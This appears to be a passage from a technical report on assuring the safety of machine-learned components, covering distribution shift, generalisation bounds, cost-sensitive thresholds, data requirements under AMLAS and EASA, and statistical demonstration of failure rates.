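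For $k = 4.75$ this comes to 0.0019, or one overrun in about 530 stops. The railway would have roughly 1,800 times as many overruns as it planned for, with the same average and standard deviation.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Overruns if distances are normal | Overruns if they follow the scaled t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 144 |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 530 |
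| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,050 |

At two standard deviations, the heavy-tailed distribution looks slightly safer than the normal one, so an engineer who compared the model with the data there would find no cause for concern. A trial of 100 stops would probably not reveal the problem either, because even with the heavy tail there is an 83% chance that no stop goes beyond the 95-metre margin.

Braband and Schäbe construct an example of a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one normally distributed measurement. They estimate the averages and spreads from samples and then, to be cautious, calculate with the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. This accounts for uncertainty about the averages and spreads but not about the assumption of a normal distribution, which they say "would have to be justified" in practice.

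The shape of the distribution matters more when the safety target is stricter. For SIL 1, the failure budget allows a dangerous misclassification rate of 2.5%. If the measurements really followed the scaled t distribution, a cut-off chosen for 2.5% would produce 2.1%, which is harmless. A cut-off chosen for 1 in 10,000, the SIL 4 limit per demand, would produce 38 in 10,000. An assessor could therefore reasonably accept the distributional assumption at SIL 1, but it would invalidate the whole claim at SIL 4.

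Predictions with many parts, such as the path of another car, have the same difficulty. Developers often express the uncertainty in a predicted path with a multidimensional normal distribution, which the National Academies say is often a poor fit. For example, a car approaching a fork will go left or right, but a single normal distribution centred between the two paths gives the highest probability to the car hitting the traffic island.

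### What a neural network relaxes

Developers who use neural networks can avoid most of the guessing about a function's form. Braband and Schäbe cite George Cybenko's 1989 theorem that a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it has enough units. Such a network could therefore fit Anscombe's arch.

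The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and it does not specify how many units are enough. It also requires the true relationship to be continuous, and Braband and Schäbe doubt that anyone can justify this assumption for all applications at once.

More importantly, a close fit to the examples does little to determine a model's output in the gaps between them. Anscombe's fourth set has no points between $x = 8$ and $x = 19$, so a network could fit the points as well as any model can and still take almost any value in between. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, as the National Academies explain. An input between training examples should get an answer between their labels, and some learning methods have difficulty with this. This assumption about the gaps is weaker than the strong assumption about the whole curve that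 it replaces. With pictures, though, the gaps cover nearly everything, because every picture is quite far from every other in raw pixels, according to the National Academies.

The tail problem also remains. A network trained on squared error to predict stopping distances learns the average distance for each set of conditions. An engineer who wants a one-in-a-million margin around that average must still choose a distribution for the errors, which is the same choice shown in the table above. A more flexible model also doesn't change where the examples came from, why some are missing or how much harm a mistake does.

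### The same distribution in training and in use

Almost all of the theory behind training assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. There are several ways for this to fail. Write $p(x,y)$ for how often input $x$ occurs together with correct answer $y$. It has two factorisations:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relationship between inputs and answers, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A person on the track is still a person at night, but the shift does harm because the model only approximates the relationship, and is most accurate where it had the most training examples.

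According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by allowing worse performance on rare cases. The overall rate rises when a rare case becomes common, as with the wheelchair users at the level crossing. If a winter timetable put half the running in darkness, the error rate of a detector trained mostly on daytime pictures would rise in the same way. The committee reports that developers often meet this problem when they train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and use it in a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans.

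In a label shift, the frequencies of the answers, $p(y)$, change, but each class looks the same as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of diseases that become more or less common with the seasons. This is the easiest shift to correct, because developers can treat it like a known skew in how cases entered the collection, and they don't have to retrain the model. Elkan (2001) proves in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that they only have to multiply the model's odds by the odds of a positive case in use and divide by the odds of one in the training data. If half of the training pictures show an obstacle but only one picture in 1,000 does in use, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%.

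Elkan's proof requires that only the frequency of positive cases has changed. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* raises a good objection to relying on this in medicine. Hospitals differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes, rather than simply in the prevalence of the disease. Similarly, obstacles on a railway are more frequent after an autumn storm, but most of the additional ones are branches, so obstacles as a class look different from those in July.

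In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites models that predicted how many patients a hospital would have. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with mild illness stayed away while complications of the new disease brought in more high-risk patients, so the old relationships no longer held. On a railway, a new rule that plastic sheeting counts as an obstacle would immediately cause a concept shift. The pictures would look the same as before, so a check on the inputs alone would not detect the change.

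The hospital example involves both kinds of change, since the pandemic also changed which patients came in. Such mixtures may well be the norm. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that when the inputs and the link change together, a correction designed for only one of those changes cannot handle the compound effect.

Sometimes the algorithm causes the shift. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describes a model that predicts congestion on a network link from past traffic. Once operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the congestion moves and the predictions become wrong. Similarly, a railway that slowed its trains wherever a model predicted trespassers would change the data it would use to check the model.

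### A guarantee and its condition

Statisticians can turn a test error into a guarantee about future errors, called a generalisation bound. The simplest uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Let $\hat L$ be a model's average loss on $n$ test examples, with each loss between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be its average loss in use. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L\;\le\;\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

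The derivation, as Seldin gives it, is short.

1. Fix the model before looking at the test examples.
2. Draw the $n$ test examples independently from the distribution of use. Their losses are then independent random numbers, each with an expected value of exactly $L$. This is the step that needs independent draws from the conditions in which the system will work.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of such numbers falls short of $L$ by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}$.
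4. Set that probability equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, which gives the square root in the bound.

With 10,000 test pictures and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.012, so a detector that gets 1% of the test pictures wrong would get at most about 2.2% wrong in use. The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve or any particular form of model, so the bound is as valid for a network with a billion parameters as for a straight line. Sharper inequalities give better figures when errors are rare, but they also need the second step.

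The first step guards against overfitting to the test examples. If developers choose among $M$ candidates by their scores on the same $n$ examples, they must replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. For 1,000 candidates, the margin grows from 0.012 to 0.022, a modest increase.

Training a network means choosing among vastly more candidates. A small network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 10,000 training examples, the formula gives a margin of about 33, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. Developers therefore need test data that played no part in training. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, likewise holds that the bound must include the additional uncertainty from fitting and evaluating on one sample. Seldin adds that selection also happens across laboratories, when many groups try models on the same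 public data set and publish the best results.

Developers can satisfy the first step by discipline. The second depends on the world. If all the test pictures come from summer, then the $L$ in the bound is the error rate in summer, and a million more summer pictures will only make that figure more precise. A bound calculated from the COVID-19 detector's original test X-rays would likewise have been correct about their sources and of no use for the Spanish hospitals. (Independence fails easily as well, since ten frames of the same cow are not ten independent draws.)

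The National Academies dismiss such guarantees in a parenthesis, saying that they "make assumptions that are violated in practice". The committee gives no figures for how often or how badly the assumptions are violated, though it later writes that the distribution "inevitably" changes in real applications. This seems right as a description of the second step, but it is not a reason to discard the bound. The bound reduces a vague worry about generalisation to one thing an assessor can ask for, which is evidence that the test examples were drawn from the conditions of use.

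### Parts replaced before they fail

Workshops have good reason to replace many parts before they fail, so maintenance records do not include how long those parts would have lasted. Training an algorithm on these records to learn when parts are due for replacement requires an assumption about the missing lifetimes, and the convenient one is that the gaps do not bias what the algorithm learns.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 door motors at the start of their fifth year, 100 would fail during the year if left alone. The workshop replaces 80 of them. If it picks them at random, perhaps because those trains happened to be in the depot, about 8 of the 80 would have failed. About 92 of the remaining 920 then fail, so the records still give the right rate, 10%, and the missing outcomes only make the sample smaller.

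If experienced fitters instead choose the 80 motors to replace by ear, and all 80 were about to fail, only 20 of the remaining 920 fail, or 2.2%. An algorithm fitted to these 920 motors learns a failure rate less than a quarter of the true one. Counting the replaced motors as survivors, an easy mistake in a spreadsheet, lowers the figure to 2%. Managers who believed it might stop having anyone listen to the motors, and they would then have 100 failures a year instead of 20.

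The records are not enough to determine which kind of workshop produced them. If we know only that the workshop replaced 80 motors and that 20 others failed, we can conclude that between 2% and 10% of motors would have failed without replacements, depending on whether none of the 80 would have failed, all of them, or some number in between. Narrowing this range requires an assumption or additional information, for instance from taking the removed motors apart. A test set does not help, because the test motors went through the same workshop.

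The usual assumption is called "missing at random", which is slightly misleading. It allows whether an outcome is missing to depend on anything in the records, but not on the outcome itself once the records are taken into account. If the fitters choose which motors to replace by a vibration reading and record it, the algorithm can compare replaced and unreplaced motors with equal readings, which it can't do if they judge by ear and record nothing. Recording the reading isn't enough if the workshop replaces every motor above a certain vibration level, because the records then contain no failures above that level and the algorithm has to extrapolate into the region where failures are most likely.

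This is similar to the case of the asthmatic pneumonia patients, whose treatment changed the outcome that the hospital recorded. Replacing a motor leaves no outcome to record, but the gap in the data is at least visible.

Recording habits can also change later, for example if a hospital starts ordering the kidney test for everybody. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) analyses such changes as a distinct type of distribution shift. Even if the patients and their diseases stay the same, the recorded inputs change, and so does the relationship a model fits between those inputs and the outcome. A workshop that had measured only motors it suspected were faulty would cause the same shift by installing sensors on all of them.

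### The harm that the loss leaves out

Even a detector with perfect probabilities needs a rule for when to brake. Let $p$ be the probability of an obstacle, $C_m$ the cost of missing one and $C_f$ the cost of a false stop. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$ and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$, so the train should brake when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a missed obstacle is 1,000 times as harmful as a false stop, the cut-off probability for stopping is 1/1001, or about 0.001. Elkan derives a more general formula that also allows for harm from correct decisions, and notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a cut-off of 0.5.

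If the probability of an obstacle is 1% on each of 1,000 separate occasions, a train with a cut-off of 0.5 never brakes and hits about ten obstacles, which does as much harm as 10,000 false stops. With a cut-off of 0.001, it brakes every time and makes about 990 false stops. The first rule therefore does about ten times as much harm as the second, even though it is right 99% of the time and the second is right only 1% of the time.

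Lowering the cut-off is trivial in code, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that such a simple adjustment works only with calibrated probabilities when the seriousness of each type of error changes. Calibration means that obstacles should appear in 0.1% of the pictures to which the model gives a probability of 0.1%. Checking this is laborious, since only about ten in 10,000 pictures with that score should contain obstacles.

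Wrong labels also matter far more at such a low cut-off. Randomly swapping 0.15% of the labels would keep the train from ever moving. That is the lowest error rate Northcutt and colleagues estimated for any of their ten test sets.

Developers can instead account for how serious each kind of error is during training. One way is to change the balance of the examples, and Elkan gives the exact factor. To make a cut-off of 0.5 behave like one of 1/1001, developers would keep one clear picture in 1,000, or give each clear picture a thousandth of the weight. The first option would discard most of the evidence about what a clear track looks like. Elkan finds that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends training on the data as they are and accounting for the seriousness of errors afterwards. That advice is from 2001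 and concerns those two families of methods, so it may not apply to deep networks.

A single ratio of 1,000 is a simplification, because the harm from an error varies from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment. The harm from missing an obstacle depends on whether it is a branch or a child and on how fast the train is going, and an emergency stop can injure standing passengers. The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions "discount rare events". They propose that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, demand lower error rates where the harm would be more severe, and weight errors in training accordingly. For the train, this would mean setting separate targets for, for example, a person on the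 track when the train is at full speed and a branch when it is at walking pace, and collecting enough labelled examples of each to show that the detector meets them.

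## The view that training data can be specified and checked

If the examples decide what a learned algorithm does, developers can treat them the way engineers treat a design. They can derive requirements for the data from the hazards, collect data that meet those requirements, and give an assessor the evidence. Supporters of this view add that people can inspect data far more easily than they can inspect a model. Developers can count the night-time pictures and check a sample of the labels before paying for any training, but they can't tell by reading ten million parameters whether a model will detect a pedestrian in dark clothing.

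Some of the failures in medicine support this argument. A requirement that X-rays of infected and uninfected patients come from the same hospitals would have stopped the COVID-19 detectors at the start. But somebody has to think of the requirement first. The methods that follow try to make that thinking systematic, mostly by starting from the hazards. SCSC's first principle is that data safety requirements must address what the data contribute to the system's hazards. Data usually become dangerous when they lose some property, such as completeness or timeliness, and what counts as a loss depends on how the data are used.

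### From hazard to data in six stages

The University of York has produced one of the most detailed methods, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). A team using AMLAS builds the safety case alongside the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a self-driving car's stop-sign detector.

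1. Scoping. Engineers work out what the component must do, whatever technology it uses. From the car's speed, its brakes and the number of pictures the camera takes of each sign, they conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. Requirements. They translate this into quantities that testers can measure on a model. In the example, a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections must be at least 0.90. It must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.
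3. Data. The team writes requirements for the data, justifies them in a report, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The developers have no hand in the verification data.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, log their design decisions and use the internal test data to choose a model.
5. Verification. Independent testers try the chosen model on the verification data. Where they can, they add a mathematical proof, for instance that fog below a certain density changes none of the model's answers on those pictures.
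6. Deployment. Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, because compressing a model to fit can make it worse. They also arrange monitoring for conditions that the safety case did not assume.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The data requirements in stage 3 concern four properties. The table adapts York's stop-sign requirements to a pedestrian detector.

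| Property | Meaning | Possible requirement for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the equipment and place of use | All pictures come from the camera model fitted to the car, on British roads |
| Accuracy | Errors in collecting, processing and labelling stay within stated limits | Each box encloses the whole pedestrian, including any part behind a parked car |
| Balance | Every class has enough examples | Adults, children and wheelchair users each appear in at least 20,000 pictures |
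| Completeness | Every class appears in all the conditions from stage 2 | Each class appears in every possible combination of rain, fog, glare, daylight and obstruction |

An assessor can check all four, but York's illustration of how a team might meet the stop-sign requirements relies heavily on judgement. The pictures came from a different camera, which the team accepts because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. That is weak evidence, given that networks in the chest X-ray studies could distinguish one manufacturer's machine from another's. The team had too few pictures of signs warning of particular animals, so it merged them into one class. This balances the classes, but the model can no longer learn to distinguish those signs. Artificial pictures make up for a shortage of heavy rain, but someone still has to show that artificial rain affects a model as real rain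 does.

These are sketches, not a real safety case. Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system and an algorithm that recommends treatment for sepsis, which is evidence that people can use the method. It is harder to say whether it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues themselves list how to justify the data properties from a safety perspective as an open question. This gap is serious because the whole view depends on a link between, say, balanced classes and fewer dangerous misses.

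### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) came to a similar position from certifying aircraft software. In 2021, it proposed shifting assurance towards "the correctness and completeness/representativeness of the data" and towards the learning process, an approach it calls learning assurance (Aviation Today, 2021).

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, sets out a W-shaped process for learning assurance. The W has two descents because the team in effect builds the model twice. On the first descent, the team sets requirements for the learned component, manages the data, plans the learning and trains the model. On the climb to the middle peak, it verifies the learning process. On the second descent,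 it turns the trained model into software for the aircraft. On the final climb, the team verifies and integrates that software, reviewers independently verify the data and the learning, and the team checks the requirements of the component and then of the larger system.

EASA breaks the process into numbered objectives in a concept paper on machine learning. Developers must write down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin. They must validate those requirements, verify the data against them throughout, and confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain. The objectives do not include methods for meeting them, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on suitable tools. According to *Formulating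 an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025), critics object that developers can verify some objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

Researchers have begun to develop methods for checking training data against a specification. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) compares the distribution of each condition in the operational design domain separately with the distribution that the developers prescribed. This would catch a dataset with too few night flights. But if the developers prescribed 10% night flights and 10% flights in rain, a dataset could pass without including any night flights in rain.

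EASA now wants to turn the framework into rules. It presents its proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes controls on the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of data, and clearly links them to the aviation safety assessment. EASA's slides on the proposal also quote the Act's duty to look for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", so a skewed sample counts as a problem of safety as well as fairness. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

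The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026. Companion reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

### Legal duties and other industries

EASA's slides quote a duty from Article 10 of the AI Act, which also requires the data sets of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. These requirements cover three of York's four properties in almost the same words. The Act requires representativeness instead of the fourth, balance, and the two can conflict.

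*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety components count as high-risk under the Act. An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess them. It can ask for the data sets and the model, and it may require retraining if it finds them insufficient. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Neither law defines that term, so it is unclear whether it includes a trained model that no longer changes. The paper also finds that notified bodies have an accepted, systematic way to assess conventional software but not learned components.

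For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety case, which Locherer and colleagues call an assurance argument. Evidence about the data supports particular claims within this larger argument, and developers can check whether those claims still hold after release. For instance, if a person detector misses somebody in more than five frames in a row, a claim has failed and the engineers must find out why.

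Nuclear regulators are more guarded, treating good data as necessary but far from sufficient. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls specifying the data "crucial" and warns that flawed data may produce flawed output. But the regulators also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They suggest getting the necessary reliability from the surrounding architecture.

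| Document | Field | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Any | Voluntary method |
| EASA concept paper | Aviation | Issue 02 dates from March 2024; Proposed Issue 03 from June 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposal of 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 | Aviation | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems in the EU | The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024; the starting date for high-risk duties came under negotiation |
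| Three regulators' paper | Nuclear power | Published in September 2024; neither requirements nor guidance |

Proposed Issue 03 extends the concept paper to reinforcement learning and to operations where no human user may be present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives 2 August 2026 as the planned start of the AI Act's high-risk duties. It also reports that negotiations on amending the Act had begun by April, so that date may have changed.

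### How many combinations are enough

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidance requires complete coverage of the operational design domain. York's completeness requirement covers every viable combination of conditions. The stop-sign example has only six conditions with three or four values each, which give 1,728 combinations, though some, such as sun glare in the dark, are impossible.

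Take eight conditions with four values each. The number of combinations is

$$4^8=65{,}536$$

A developer who wanted 100 pictures of each would need more than 6.5 million pictures, many of them of weather that seldom occurs. A cheaper target is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight conditions, and each choice allows 4 × 4 pairs of values:

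$$\binom{8}{2}\times 4\times 4=28\times 16=448$$

Every picture contains 28 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen pictures can cover all 448, and a few thousand can cover each pair 100 times. That is feasible for almost any project.

Pairwise coverage also proves much less. There are 56 × 64 = 3,584 combinations of three conditions, and each picture contains 56 of them, so a set of 30 pictures must miss more than half. One of the difficult cases that York's team would add for verification, obscured signs in fog and low light, combines three conditions. Software testers like pairwise coverage because many programming faults depend on only one or two conditions. There is less reason to expect this of a camera model, since fog, dusk and obstruction each remove a little information from the picture, and the model may fail only when all three are present.

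Pairwise coverage is still a good minimum. It would have revealed that the collection had no rainy nights, which the developers missed when they checked one condition at a time. But all of these counts depend on the list of eight conditions being right. EASA's MLEAP research project has studied the separate problem of whether such a list can ever be complete.

### Representative data or enough leaks

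The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* asks for training data that represent the operating environment and cover all operating scenarios. It's hard to do both with one dataset when hazards are rare.

Suppose a plant operator trains an algorithm to recognise leaking pipes from sound recordings, and one recording in 1,000 contains a leak. A representative test set of 10,000 recordings has about ten leaks. If the algorithm finds all ten, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 74% of such leaks, because an algorithm that found 74% would still get all ten about one time in 20. Ten examples are also very few for the algorithm to learn from. So the developers collect more recordings of leaks until they make up half of the data. If the algorithm then found all 5,000 leaks in a test set of 10,000, the operator could conclude with the same confidence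 that it finds more than 99.9% of such leaks.

In exchange, the algorithm's scores stop being real probabilities. Elkan's correction by prior odds turns a score $s$ back into a real probability $p$, where $\pi_t$ is the share of leaks in training and $\pi_u$ the share in use:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi_u/(1-\pi_u)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

The shares are the same as in the earlier example of obstacle pictures, so a score of 0.9 again means odds of 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An engineer who read the score as a probability would expect a leak in nine out of ten inspections but find one in about every 112. The score has to reach 0.999 before the real probability of a leak is one half.

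The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common leaks are. If the algorithm finds 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other recordings, then 99% of its alarms in the half-and-half test set are real. In use, 100,000 recordings would contain 100 leaks and produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so 9% of the alarms would be real. Engineers who have to check about eleven alarms to find one leak may well stop checking them.

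Developers can avoid most of this by using different data for different purposes. They can use an enriched set to train the algorithm and measure misses, and a representative set to measure false alarms and the real frequency of leaks. The correction still fails if the extra leaks differ in kind from real ones. For example, if technicians made most of the extra leaks by opening a valve on a test rig, the algorithm may learn to recognize the sound of the rig instead of the sound of a leak.

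### When the agent produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, there may be no existing dataset to inspect. A program, called an agent, tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, usually in a simulator, and its own actions determine which situations it learns from. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts York's method to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL.

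For a system trained in a simulator, the four properties apply to the simulator and the training. The simulated sensor readings must resemble those of the real machine (relevance), the simulator must reproduce real motion (accuracy) and cover the operating environment (completeness), and the training must return to situations often enough (balance). Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they work.

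One example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. The developers tested the trained agent in 1,000 random trials, then passed it to the verification team, which ran 500 random trials and then 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' test | Random verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
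| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of trials | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the agent fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise going back to the data stage. The longer time in unsafe zones looks like a real weakness, but the fall to 57.6% could easily be chance, since 250 trials leave a margin of about six percentage points either way. Similarly, 60.2% in 1,000 trials is hardly enough to show that the true rate reaches 60%. The developers' pass on unsafe zones was also doubtful, because the requirement sets a limit for every mission and an average of 15.9 is compatible with many missions above 20.

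Learning by reward also upsets the order of the stages. Developers write the reward function in stage 4, but it influences where the agent goes and therefore what data it gets, which they were supposed to settle in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

### Good data and an unsafe model

The main objection is that a model can fail its safety requirement even when its training set meets every data requirement. A program that faithfully implements a design has the properties that engineers have proved for that design. Engineers cannot infer a trained model's safety from its data in the same way, because even flawless examples do little to determine how the model behaves on inputs that fall between them.

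York's answer is that the data stage was never meant to show this. In the AMLAS safety argument, the claim about data requirements is only that they make it *possible* to develop a model that meets the safety requirements. Verification, done by other people with other data, checks whether a particular model meets them. EASA's process separates the two stages in the same way. The separation worked in the delivery example, where the model passed the developers' tests but the independent team found the weakness.

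This answers the objection, but it also reduces what the data requirements can establish by themselves. They make a bad model less likely and help engineers look for the cause when a test fails. They also make test results more reliable. A guarantee calculated from test results holds only if the test examples came from the conditions of use, so anyone who prefers to measure failure rates still needs to have those examples specified and checked.

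The final claim that the model is safe rests on verification, which also has limits. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems. Formal proofs can fill some gaps, but current techniques can't handle many of the networks that industry uses, and the proof about fog covers only fog and only the pictures in the verification set. York also wants that set to overrepresent difficult cases. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the detector's error rate on such a set doesn't estimate how often it will miss a pedestrian on an ordinary road. To estimate that, testers need a sample in which easy and difficult cases occur as often as they do in traffic.

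## The view that the failure rate should be measured

Testers can measure how often the finished algorithm fails dangerously if they can draw a sample in which easy and difficult cases occur as often as they do in use. This is more direct than asking whether the training data were good. Engineers who favour this approach treat the algorithm as a statistical component. They estimate its rate of dangerous failure and count that rate against the whole system's failure budget, as they would for a relay or a brake valve. Wrong labels and missing situations then matter only through the failures they cause, and a large enough sample of real use would include those failures even if nobody found the flaw in the data.

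Even a fixed model has a failure probability, because its inputs arrive at random, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains. If $\Pr(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use, the probability of failure is the total for all the inputs that the model $f$ gets wrong:

$$p=\sum_{x\,:\,f(x)\ \text{wrong}}\Pr(x)$$

The same model can therefore have a low failure probability on one railway line and a high one on another.

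### Dividing up the budget

Braband and Schäbe work through such a budget for their "left" or "right" sorting device. Suppose the device is a sensor in a train doorway. Its readings are lower when somebody is standing there ("left") and higher when the doorway is clear ("right"), and each kind of reading follows a bell curve. The device reports a clear doorway when the reading is above a cut-off $z$. The dangerous error is to report a clear doorway when a person is in it. Its probability is the part of the left curve that extends beyond the cut-off:

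$$\alpha=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

Here $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the average and spread of the left readings, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The opposite error is a false alarm at a clear doorway, and its probability is the area under the right curve below $z$.

The engineers have only estimates of the averages and spreads, so they calculate with the unfavourable confidence limits. More of the left curve extends beyond the cut-off if that curve is wider or lies further to the right, so they use upper confidence limits for both $\sigma_L$ and $m_L$. More of the right curve falls below the cut-off if it is wider or lies further to the left, so for that curve they use an upper limit for the spread and a lower limit for the average. (Braband and Schäbe's prose agrees with this, but their printed formulas swap the limits for the two averages,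 which would make the device look safer than it is.)

At SIL 1, the device may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this 0.1 to hardware faults and half to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's half:

$$0.05=\alpha+2\gamma$$

The probability that a true value lies beyond its confidence limit is $\gamma$. It counts twice because $\alpha$ depends on two estimates, $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$. The chosen values are $\alpha=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.0125$.

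Suppose the readings average 10 with a person in the doorway and 15 without, each with a spread of 1. If the engineers have 100 readings of people, the limits are about 10.2 for the average and 1.19 for the spread, which puts the cut-off at 12.6. The device then gives a false alarm at fewer than 1% of clear doorways. With only ten readings, the cut-off rises to 14.8 and the false alarm rate to 42%. Too little data therefore makes the device less useful but not less safe.

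The same calculation for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, gives a cut-off of about 16.1 with 100 readings. That is above the average reading for a clear doorway, so the device would report a person in nearly nine out of ten clear doorways. The cut-off would also depend on the bell curve more than four spreads from the centre, where a wrong choice of distribution matters most.

A real network has millions of parameters and no known curves. Braband and Schäbe pose even a modest extension as a research challenge, in which an engineer must build a classifier and a valid safety argument for it from labelled points with two measurements each, without knowing what produced them. Other engineers run the model and count its failures without analysing it at all.

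### The rule of three

Suppose an algorithm fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper limit, testers look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

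$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the SIL 4 limit per demand. For 99% confidence, they need about 46,000. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 trials for 95% confidence, and if two occur, about 63,000.

The rule also applies to hours of continuous running. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The first figure demonstrates a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, while the second demonstrates 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the lenient end throughout, so their tables require only 300,000 hours for SIL 1.

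A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 16 hours a day would take 19 days to collect 300,000 hours and 51 years to collect 300 million. Braband and Schäbe conclude from practical experience that such totals are hard to accumulate, and that assessors will still have to analyse the model.

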